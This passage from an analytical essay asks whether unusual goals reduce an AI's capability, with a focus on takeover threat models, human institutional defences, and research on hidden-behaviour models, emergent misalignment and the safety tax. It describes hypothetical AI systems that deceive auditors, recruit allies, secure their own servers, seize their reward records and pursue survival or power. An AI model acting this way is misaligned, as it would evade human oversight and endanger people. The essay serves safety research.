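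Carlsmith lists other ways good values could lose. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to think about whether a plan causes suffering while a less careful competitor goes ahead. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Many of these handicaps depend on the opponent, since a bad value system could have scruples of its own. He admits that picking locusts from the whole range of possible values is a little like cheating, because real competition may never produce them. He also doubts that competitors form a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

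How much locusts matter depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. One commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that defence does, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith was less sure that anyone could know, but concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail in important ways. He also thought the best futures would probably need strong limits on competition, despite the risk that whoever enforced those limits would become a tyrant.

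### What the rival does for humans

Selection could therefore favour rivals with no interest in people. Lumpenspace says that a real superintelligence might be completely indifferent to whether humans survive. A penalised AI that loses to a rival is less of a threat, but people are safer only if the rival protects them, deliberately or by accident. Four cases show how the outcome for people depends on the rival.

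People would fare best if an aligned rival were strong enough to stop the penalised system when it acted. That rival might well be the system without the penalty, if developers rewarded it for serving people and it adopted that goal. But an aligned system has to keep people alive as well as win, which puts it at a disadvantage. In the invented chess ratings used earlier, a 100-point penalty gives an otherwise equal rival an expected score of 64%. If protecting people lowered that rival's rating by 60 points, its expected score would fall to 56%, and if it lowered the rating by 100 points, the two systems would be level. The aligned system might also win too late to stop a pandemic or a war that its opponent had started. An aligned rival therefore needs a lead greater than the disadvantage of protecting people, and the penalty adds to that lead.

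An aligned rival may also be late, becoming strong enough to protect people only after the misaligned system would have taken control without a penalty. The penalty then saves people only if it delays the takeover until the rival is ready. A three-month delay is enough if the rival would be one month late, but not if it would be six months late. If the misaligned system gains influence without a decisive strategic advantage, a late rival can still compete for what remains. But it starts with fewer resources, and copying the leader's strategy would at best preserve its small share.

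If the rival is indifferent to humans, the penalty may only change which AI takes over. The winner could be more dangerous than the system it defeated, because it would be just as indifferent to people but have no penalty limiting its capabilities. The rivalry might still help people if two evenly matched systems stopped each other from gaining a decisive advantage, or if one exposed the other's plans. An indifferent AI might also police its competitors for its own reasons and protect people for a while by accident. But this would give it no reason to keep protecting them once its competitors were gone, and a conflict between two such systems could destroy much that people depend on. Adding more indifferent rivals therefore lowers a penalised system's chance of winning, but does not by itself improve the outlook for people.

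Finally, the two systems might not fight. Suppose the penalised AI would have a 36% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. The penalised AI could then expect about 29% of the original total from fighting, and its rival about 51%. Both would do better by agreeing to give the penalised AI any share between 29% and 49%. If a larger penalty cut its chance of winning to 9%, the range would fall to between 7% and 27%, but both would still prefer a deal in that range to war. The penalty determines how the two systems divide the total, and people get a share only if one of the systems cares about them or needs their help. A heavy penalty might also make the weaker system keener to find allies, which could leave people facing both systems.

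A deal could also help people. An aligned rival might offer the penalised AI some resources in return for leaving humans alone, and a paperclip maximiser that expected to lose a war would have good reason to accept. Locusts would not, because they want to consume everything. Carlsmith sees some hope that better technology will make it easier to coordinate and so avoid wasteful conflict. But the same technology would make it easier for two systems that care nothing about people to divide the world between them.

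## The view that human institutions set a higher bar than human individuals

Even without a rival AI to protect people, an AI that tried to take control would face organised opposition from companies, armies, courts and the engineers who run the power grid. Some critics of the case for catastrophe think these groups are much harder to beat than any individual human expert. If the critics are right, an AI could be superhuman by the usual standard but only slightly more capable than the people trying to stop it, and a moderate capability penalty could remove that advantage.

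### Why beating an expert is not enough

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges the assumption that an AI more intelligent than a person would also be better than humanity at gaining power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage has little to do with his own intelligence and comes instead from knowledge accumulated by earlier people and from things like banks and instant messaging that let huge numbers of people work together.

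An AI twice as intelligent as any person would therefore use the same technology as everyone else, not technology twice as good, though it might be able to buy more of it. To build something much better, it would have to match the work of a whole society. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the extraordinarily gifted mathematician John von Neumann.

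Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating. But she thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, and how much of it they direct at taking power. If a tenth of all AI work comes from goal-directed systems, a tenth of that work serves the systems' own goals, and a tenth of that goes into a takeover, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would supply 300,000 workers for the attempt, about as many as three Manhattan Projects. A 50% efficiency penalty would still leave the equivalent of more than one Manhattan Project, while a 90% penalty would leave less than a third of one.

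But on some problems, a group can do no better than its best member. Grace notes that if the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, society can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best individual, yet ahead of all humanity. If a takeover depended on one insight of this kind, such as how to build a weapon that no human team could devise, institutions would set no higher bar than individuals do.

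She also points out that intelligence doesn't seem to bring people much power. By the estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. This is fairly weak evidence about AI. As one reader replied, the people with the highest incomes may have IQs well above 130, a range that studies rarely cover.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. One such version would replace "an AI smarter than a person" with "AI systems that are together more capable than human society", which repairs the logic but sets a much higher bar.

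### People with tools

Institutions also use machines, including AI, which is why Grace calls human-level capability a moving target. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If there are non-agentic tools, which do tasks on request rather than pursue goals, for everything that agents do well, people with those tools may not be far behind the agents.

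Grace gives some reasons to expect a gap anyway. It may be impossible to train very capable tools without producing agents by accident. An agent can also fit every step of a project to its final goal, which a tool that handles only one step can't do. And it is easier to use one's own skill than a separate tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can use a calculator for a large financial decision. A takeover would probably involve months of preparation, when defenders would have time to use their tools, and perhaps a few hours of fast attack, when they wouldn't.

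A penalty would directly weaken one of these advantages, an agent's ability to fit each step to its goal. An agent benefits from this only if it can do it with little effort, and goal–heuristic entanglement makes that harder when the goal is unusual. Entanglement doesn't cause this problem for a tool doing the job its developers trained it for.

One reader objected that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will beat a person working with an AI, because the person only slows the team down. This seems right about fast work, but Grace claims only that people with tools might not be far behind agents.

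In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained it through technology. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

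They accept that chess is an exception. A person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, because chess rewards rapid calculation. They expect few important tasks to be like this. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in other areas people are already close to the limit, because the world is too random for anyone to do much better. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of them using simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by experiments in which an AI changes someone's stated belief, or talks a participant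 into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

Critics reject the broader view. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool, especially one that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. But even if the predicted limits on forecasting and persuasion hold, they protect people less than they seem to. An AI that can't forecast elections will struggle with a ten-year political scheme, but it doesn't need that skill to break into a computer network. Grace also observes that AI has plenty of room to beat people at competitive tasks, because a small advantage can be enough to win.

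### Where institutional strength comes from

Institutions have several different strengths, and a penalty doesn't interact with all of them in the same way.

Division of labour narrows an AI's lead over human institutions. A security team with specialists in networks, hardware and fraud is harder to beat than any one of its members. Copies of an AI can divide work too, so the team's advantage matters most against a single system or a small group. A capability penalty adds to it, since an AI only slightly better than the whole team would lose its lead if the penalty made it worse at several parts of the job.

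Physical control is different, because people can use it to end a contest that they are losing. AI runs on machines that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently supply all three. Engineers can also install circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower progress than several forecasters, including Kokotajlo, but in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), they all agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of data centres or nuclear weapons. While people keep physical control, the AI has to do much more than outwit them. But it can wait, and if it secures its own supplies, perhaps by recruiting people to rent servers, people lose that advantage. Physical control therefore mostly delays a patient AI. A penalty can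 lengthen the delay by making the AI slower to plan and build an independent supply, which also gives people more chances to notice.

Law and money mostly delay an AI as well. Grace describes a world in which AI systems can't own property or vote, and their owners keep whatever the systems earn. Employers might also prefer a person with tools to a slightly better AI that they can't trust. These conditions slow an AI's accumulation of resources without making it less able. A capability penalty adds little while the AI does the paid work its training rewarded, but it matters more when the AI tries to serve two goals at once. Grace imagines a system that writes advertisements that satisfy the client and also slightly advance its own aims. Its learned shortcuts might fail when it pursues those aims.

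Grace uses corporations to show that society can live with powerful organisations whose goals differ somewhat from its own. Corporations seek power and have abilities far beyond any individual's, yet people do not usually regard them as a threat to human existence. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the police. An AI made of copies with the same goal would have no such employees, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

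Independent checks can narrow the margin a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor note that financial controls, audits and safety rules already surround important decisions, and they expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. Suppose an AI has to pass ten checks and has a 95% chance at each. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 60%, and a penalty that lowers its chance at each check to 90% reduces the overall chance to about 35%. But if all ten rely on the same detector and share its mistakes, they amount to one check, and the penalty lowers the AI's chance only from 95% to 90%.

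Gradual promotion may catch an AI that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally, but is less likely to catch one that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it.

Non-agentic tools also narrow the margin, and they can improve as fast as the AI does. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) gives the example of fuzzers, programs that automatically test software for flaws. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Language models now do similar work for defenders.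 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with first flagging a break-in by AI agents in July 2026.

### Why a narrow margin makes the penalty matter

When human defenders improve faster by adopting new tools, the same penalty delays a takeover for longer. As described earlier, a level penalty P delays a takeover by P/g years, where g is the yearly growth in AI's lead over the defenders. That growth equals AI's yearly improvement minus the defenders' yearly improvement from new tools, so g is smaller when the defenders improve faster.

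In this invented example, AI gains 100 points a year on some scale of ability, and an unusual goal lowers its score by 60 points once.

| Defenders' yearly gain | Yearly growth in AI's lead | Delay from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 7 months |
| 50 | 50 | about 14 months |
| 80 | 20 | 3 years |
| 100 | 0 | no limit |

If defenders never improve, the penalty makes little difference. If they improve almost as fast as the AI, the penalty gives people years instead of months before the AI makes up the loss. If they improve just as fast, the AI never makes it up.

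A growth penalty also delays the AI more when its lead grows slowly. Suppose the penalty cuts the AI's yearly gain from 100 points to 90. The AI then takes about 11% longer to build any given lead over defenders who never improve. But if the defenders gain 80 points a year, the lead grows by 10 points a year instead of 20, so building it takes twice as long.

This is the main reason someone who accepts Grace's view should care about a penalty that people who expect a vast margin would ignore. However, the calculation assumes that the AI doesn't get rid of the penalty by learning new shortcuts, and that tools are useful from the day an organisation adopts them. It also counts only the tools that organisations adopt.

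### How Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed

That last assumption is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology largely because they think organisations adopt it slowly. Slow adoption limits how much power organisations give AI, but it also means many defenders will be using older tools.

Their later writing keeps the core of their view but states its limits more clearly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* holds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system itself, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, they accept that things "would not be normal at all" if strong AGI arrived within a decade, where strong AGI means AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They don't expect such AI to come from the laboratory alone, because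 they think building it would require slow feedback from the real world. They also say that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

Both sides in that statement agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that other controls can help with weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. So the two sides disagree partly about how superhuman AI will become.

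The May 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted much of their economic argument but was more worried than they were about safety. They stress that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack adequate defences and will be at real risk. They propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay experts to find flaws in public systems, or have companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders more carefully. Institutions could therefore develop much of the strength that the view depends on, but they don't have it yet.

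### Replies about institutional weakness

Perhaps the most obvious reply is that institutions are slow and divided. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree about the US government, and they blame excessive procedure and too many officials who can block a decision. They note that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency rules, even though people on both sides of the AI debate support them. Even a system only slightly more capable than a large company could do a great deal in the six months that a committee takes to agree on a response.

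However, institutions that are slow to act before an attack may still respond quickly once it begins. When worms began to spread through the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies then repaired their software, improved browsers and paid people to report flaws. The attackers succeeded for a while despite being far less capable than the society they attacked, but the damage was recoverable and they weren't trying to disable the people who would repair it. A slightly superior AI that was trying to disable those people could use the same delay to do much more damage.

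An AI could also recruit institutions instead of fighting them. Grace worries that AI systems might persuade people to hand over power by making a moving claim to be an oppressed minority. An AI could also offer a struggling company higher profits or a government an advantage over its enemies. None of this requires superhuman persuasion, because the people who accept may believe the deal is in their interest. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion doesn't cover such cases, and they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies might have some of the strongest reasons to accept. So this reply still holds when the AI has only a slight lead, since a potential ally needs only to be useful, though a penalty would make the AI somewhat less so.

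Deceiving institutions is harder than recruiting them. To hide a plan for years from auditors, engineers and rival firms, an AI has to avoid mistakes that any one of them might notice. A vastly superior system might manage this, but one only slightly better than an organisation would probably need luck or inattentive overseers, and a capability penalty would make it commit more mistakes.

Another common reply is that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one opening. This is true of many kinds of damage. An AI that could get into one badly protected hospital could kill people there, however well the banks were defended. But taking control of a country would require many openings, and the AI would then have to keep control while people tried to take it back. The reply therefore gives more reason to think a slightly superior AI could cause a disaster than to think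 it could gain lasting control.

A pandemic could be an exception, because a single release might do irreversible harm on a huge scale. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack still requires several steps, including obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and applying practical skills that written instructions don't convey. Defenders have a chance to stop the attack at each step. That makes a slightly superior AI less likely to succeed, but it would need to complete them all only once.

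Finally, defenders who rely on AI inherit its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when many applications use the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defensive tools built on the same model as the attacker may overlook the same things it does. A tool might even turn out to be an agent with aims of its own. Grace allows that this could happen by accident in training.

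This reply is at least as serious when the AI has only a slight lead, because the defenders' tools may be what keeps the lead small. Suppose good tools had reduced the AI's lead from 500 points to 50. A 100-point penalty would then put the defenders ahead, but if the tools failed during an attack, the penalised AI would lead by 400. Defenders can reduce this risk by using tools from several developers, along with simpler software that contains no language model, such as fuzzers, though many small organisations would struggle to pay for all of these.

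## How large the penalty is, and which goals pay it

A capability penalty helps defenders only if it applies to the AI systems that threaten them. There is reason to think that many dangerous systems would face a small penalty, and that a system that cares about people might face a larger one.

### Which goals would cost more

In the comments on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis, Christiano gives three ways some goals could reduce an AI's capability more than others. All three would apply even to a system trained for its goal from the start, so they are separate from goal–heuristic entanglement.

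One possible source of the penalty is internal policing. A powerful agent may contain many processes, and some may spread through it because they are good at spreading, whether or not they serve its goal. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep suppressing them, while one that only wants more influence could let them compete and change its character, as long as the result was still good at gaining influence. Similarly, a fundraising department that grows for the sake of growth is a problem for a charity, but less of one for a company that only wants to grow. But Christiano allows that any competent agent may need this discipline, in which case influence-seekers would have little advantage.

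Goals about the outside world may also carry a larger penalty than goals about signals. Some useful learning algorithms may work by improving something the system can observe directly, such as a score. Making such a system pursue the actual number of paperclips, rather than just the number its sensors report, might take a constant fraction of its resources. If the system reinvests its resources, losing that fraction every year would slow its growth, making this a growth penalty. An AI whose only goal was a high score would avoid this penalty. Christiano thinks this may be the policing problem restated.

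Finally, he suggests that complex goals would take up capacity. A capable system's ordinary behaviour may have to reflect its goal, and each part that acts on the goal would then need some representation of it. If the goal takes up a billionth of the system's storage, copying it into a million parts would use only 0.1% of the storage, but a hundred million copies would use 10%. The system could instead store a short pointer to the goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer may be longer than the simplest goals.

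Human values are complicated and mostly concern the outside world, so they do badly on all three counts. Christiano says that when he imagines the orthogonality thesis failing, human values seem a much more likely exception than paperclips. Arbital also reports that he gives significant probability to a worse outcome, in which powerful AI systems of limited size can keep only some goals stable as they reflect on themselves, and human-friendly goals aren't among them. This isn't his main expectation.

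Christiano offers no figures for these costs, and thinks the more important point is that nobody really knows what is going on. In an exchange with him, Yudkowsky was 99% confident that a paperclip maximiser could be at least 95% as efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% was far too high even for 50% efficiency, but he would still call the 50% claim "very likely", so he too doubted that the penalty had to exceed one half. Both were talking about the best possible agent with a given goal, however, and an AI that acquired its goal by accident could do worse.

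### Harmful goals and unusual goals

Dangerous goals need not be strange, although the standard example, making paperclips, is both. Suppose an AI trained to write software ends up wanting to arrange a few pebbles in neat rows. This goal is harmless but very unusual, so the AI would incur a penalty if the entanglement argument is right. The ruthless money-maker described earlier would be far more dangerous and might incur no penalty.

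Reward is probably the clearest case of a dangerous goal that would reduce an AI's capability very little. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward, so an AI whose goal was reward itself would have learned shortcuts that fit that goal almost perfectly. A goal of survival may fit nearly as well. An agent on a long project fails if it crashes, runs out of money or loses access to its tools, so training on such projects tends to reward staying in operation. A goal of gaining power is similar, since many business and research tasks reward an agent for getting money, information and other people's help.

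An AI with one of these goals might still be less capable if it pursued the goal by unfamiliar means. An AI that wants reward can keep doing good work, which it has practised many times. It could also try to seize the computer that records its reward and defend it against its developers, which it has presumably practised much less. The size of the penalty may therefore depend on the plan as well as the goal. An AI that gained power by running successful companies might lose almost no capability, while one that had to fight for power might lose a lot.

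Language models also learn from human writing, which makes some goals more familiar to them than others. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* thought such models could pursue any plausibly human goal. The commenter added that this was most true before developers trained them on outcomes, but guessed that some of the flexibility survives that training. Human writing is full of people who want money, revenge or power, and has very few who want only paperclips. If the commenter is right, the penalty gives people much less protection from the most harmful goals than from the strangest ones.

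### Agents that receive a new reward

The most direct way to look for a penalty is to train an agent and then change what counts as success. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the ability to cope with this change "task generalisation" and gives the example of an agent trained to keep a room at 22°C that then has to keep it at 18°C. "Zero-shot" means the agent gets no practice with the new target before the test.

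*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested eleven methods of preparing an agent for rewards it has never seen. Each agent first learned from recorded experience that contained no rewards. It then received a task, usually as 10,000 example situations with the reward for each, and had to act on it immediately, without planning or further learning. The 13 tasks included reaching points in a maze and making a simulated four-legged body jump. For comparison, a standard algorithm trained a specialist agent for each task on the same recordings.

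The best-performing method relies on a way of separating what an agent knows about its environment from what it wants. For a given policy π and reward r, the value of each action is

Q = M × r

where M records how often the agent can expect to visit each situation in the future, counting later visits for less, and r lists the reward in each situation. M doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent can learn it in advance for a whole family of policies and combine it with any reward later. This puts the agent between Millidge's slow planner and his stored policy for a single goal.

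This method averaged 81% of the specialists' performance across all the tasks and recordings, with ten random seeds for each setting. On the most favourable set of recordings it reached 85%. The next-best method reached 74%, and most of the others were inconsistent.

The mathematics also implies a larger penalty for some rewards than for others. An agent can't store M in full, so it compresses M into d numbers for each situation, and the resulting policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. For rewards outside that family, the agent's policy is only approximate. Touati and colleagues used d = 50 for most tasks and d = 100 for the maze. A larger d covers more rewards but takes more capacity, so an agent of limited size must perform poorly on some goals.

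The 19% shortfall is the closest available figure to a capability penalty, but it measures how much performance agents lose by being generalists. These agents never had an earlier goal, so they had no old habits to interfere with a new one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from methods that use arbitrary rewards to guide learning. An agent trained hard on one arbitrary reward would be a better model of a system whose goal has changed, and it might do much worse than 81% at first. However, an AI with a new goal could also stop to plan or practise, which these agents could not do. Touati and colleagues also note that their experiments were small and that their simulated worlds had no randomness.

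### Language models trained to behave badly

Researchers can also give a language model a hidden behaviour and look for side effects. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or having secret geopolitical loyalties. They taught the behaviours through example conversations or invented documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess.

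The researchers examined three of the models for wider damage. On four tests of instruction-following, the models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. They sometimes invented facts, wandered off the subject or made inappropriate remarks, which the researchers thought was normal for narrow training on a fairly small model. Their hidden behaviours were mild: optimism in certain contexts, increasing pep and self-promotion. Because the comparison is with the original model, the 4.6% loss includes any damage that the same amount of training on something harmless would have done.

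In an earlier batch of models, a training error could easily have been mistaken for a capability penalty caused by a goal. Some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of its responses in a targeted test. The researchers traced the problem to faulty training data. After they corrected it, the rate fell to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

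Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how well the models concealed their behaviour. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the most effective extra tool. The models therefore often succeeded at something close to a hidden aim, but the researchers had trained them to do this, so concealment was a rewarded goal rather than an unusual one.

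In other experiments, bad behaviour spreads without anyone teaching it directly. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Asked about unrelated subjects, the model began to suggest violence as a way to make quick money and to call for the eradication of humanity.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets that can produce the effect. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training, and expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for the model to get worse. If a model behaved badly in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, its shift would be (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. They measured capability separately, with science questions, mathematical word problems and a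 test of following exact instructions. These are the averages over all 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points:

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
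| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The last two models barely changed their behaviour, so their steady capability scores are weak evidence of whether misalignment reduces capability. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B are more informative because all four became clearly more misaligned. Their capability scores fell by at most 1.7 points and in three cases rose slightly.

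The share of coherent answers, however, fell by 11 to 27 points in six of the models, and a model that often rambles would have trouble carrying out a long plan. Domingues and colleagues regard this loss as a side effect of the training, because it doesn't consistently increase with misalignment. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost the most coherence, but its behaviour shifted only moderately. But they also raise the concern that some of Ministral-3-14B's apparent misalignment may really be lost ability.

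Twelve of the datasets have a harmless version with the same questions but good answers, and models trained on these versions showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the bad behaviour. But the capability figures in the table compare each model with itself before this training, so they don't separate the capability lost to misalignment from the capability lost to the training itself.

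*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models above 200 billion parameters. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion. Models mastered their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early could prevent misalignment and keep over 90% of task performance. For closed models, where outsiders can't choose an earlier version, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

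These percentages measure how much performance is lost by preventing misalignment. The better-behaved version performed slightly worse, by less than a tenth where early stopping worked, so the misaligned version was if anything slightly more capable at the task its training rewarded. This fits the distinction between harmful and unusual goals. The models became more harmful while getting more practice at the same task, so there was no reason for them to become worse at it.

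### What safety training costs

Refusing dangerous requests is a harmless goal, but for a model whose latest training rewarded only solving hard problems, it is an unusual one. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by comparing a model's reasoning performance J before and after safety training:

change = J(after) − J(before)

If the change is negative, its size is the tax. If reasoning stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

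Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in a reasoning model called s1.1-32B. They trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals, going through the set five times. One set of examples paired every refusal with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!" The other had long reasoning that varied with the question. The reasoning score in this table is the average of three tests, two of mathematics and one of advanced science:

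| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After adding reasoned refusals | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals made it very safe but removed about 49% of its reasoning score, leaving the score lower than before the model learned to reason at length. Training it on reasoned refusals removed about 11%, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the test questions.

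A loss of one half would be a huge capability penalty, but most of it probably comes from how the researchers taught the new goal. A model that sees the same one-line thought 5,000 times learns to stop thinking early, and competition mathematics requires long thinking. Results for two other models also suggest that the method matters. On the science test, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost about 15 points after training on short refusals but only 1 after training on reasoned ones. Huang and colleagues suspect the reasoned refusals did less harm because a related DeepSeek model had written them, so they resembled what the model already did. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points after training on reasoned refusals, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer, a safer goal can't explain that loss.

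The experiments also used only supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. Huang and colleagues say the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own attempts.

Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. This seems to contradict the results for short refusals, but a brief argument about the question is very different from one fixed sentence. *SAVeR²* first trains a model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult questions and rewards the model for answers that a program can check, to try to avoid the loss altogether. According to *A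 Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier methods reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

The capability penalty in well-designed training is probably much closer to a few percent than to one half. But developers keep it that low by working hard to limit how much capability an AI loses when they train it to have a goal they want. If an AI acquired a goal by accident, nobody would be trying to fit the goal to its habits, unless the AI did so itself. Its penalty could therefore be larger than the lowest figures reported for safety training.

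### What the scores leave out

None of these studies estimates the capability penalty directly. The language-model experiments make a narrow change to a model and then mostly test it on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics problems, that its earlier training had rewarded. The scores don't show how well the model would pursue an unusual goal, just as an accountant's exam results wouldn't show how good the accountant was at embezzling.

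It is also doubtful that these models have new goals. A model that gives bad medical advice and then makes cruel remarks may have only learned a pattern of answering badly, which may require no planning. The entanglement argument is about systems that pursue goals over time, so it may not apply to such a model.

Small losses can add up over a long project. If a project has 100 steps that all have to succeed, lowering the success rate at each step from 99.5% to 99% cuts the chance of finishing from about 61% to about 37%. Short tests may miss a difference that small. In the 200-problem test of mathematical word problems that Domingues and colleagues used, half a percentage point is one problem. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would lose less than the 100-step calculation suggests, but its skill at repairing them also needs testing.

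To measure the penalty, researchers would have to give two systems the same unusual goal and score how well each achieves the goal itself on long tasks. The systems would have to be equal except that only one has shortcuts that fit the goal.

### An experiment that would measure the penalty

Researchers could do this in a sealed simulation of a small country, where an agent makes thousands of decisions about farms, roads and trade. One possible goal is to make the country rich. An unusual alternative is to build as many lighthouses as possible. Starting from identical models, the researchers would create two kinds of agent with equal amounts of training:

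1. A switched agent trains for wealth and then gets a short period of further training that changes its goal to lighthouses.
2. A matched agent trains for lighthouses from the start and then gets an equally long period of further training that leaves its goal alone.

Both agents then try to build lighthouses. In an invented result, the matched agent builds 80 and the switched agent builds 68. The penalty is

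1 − 68/80 = 15%

The matched agent's extra training matters because training can reduce an agent's capability even when its goal stays the same. If that agent could build 82 lighthouses before the extra training and 80 after it, an unusual goal did not cause the drop, and using 82 as the baseline would overstate the penalty.

Before trusting the result, the researchers would have to check that the switched agent wants lighthouses. They could put it in new situations where it has to choose between a lighthouse and a profitable harbour. If it keeps choosing harbours, it may be building few lighthouses because it still wants wealth, not because it has lost ability. They should also run the experiment in reverse, switching agents from lighthouses to wealth, in case training for one of the goals makes agents unusually adaptable.

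Other versions could change one condition at a time. If entanglement causes the penalty, it should be smaller for a goal closer to wealth, such as owning as much farmland as possible. Longer projects would show whether small losses add up, and extra time to think would show how much of the loss an agent can recover by planning. The researchers could also let the switched agent practise, which would turn the zero-shot test into what *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls transfer learning. The penalty would be temporary if the agent caught up after a little practice, a level penalty if it stayed 15% behind, and a growth penalty if it kept falling further behind as both agents improved.

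Teams of people with good software could play the same simulation. Their scores would show the AI's margin over human defenders on the same scale as the penalty, so researchers could compare the two directly. Since the penalty depends on how unusual a goal is, not how harmful it is, nobody would have to train an agent to pursue a dangerous goal.

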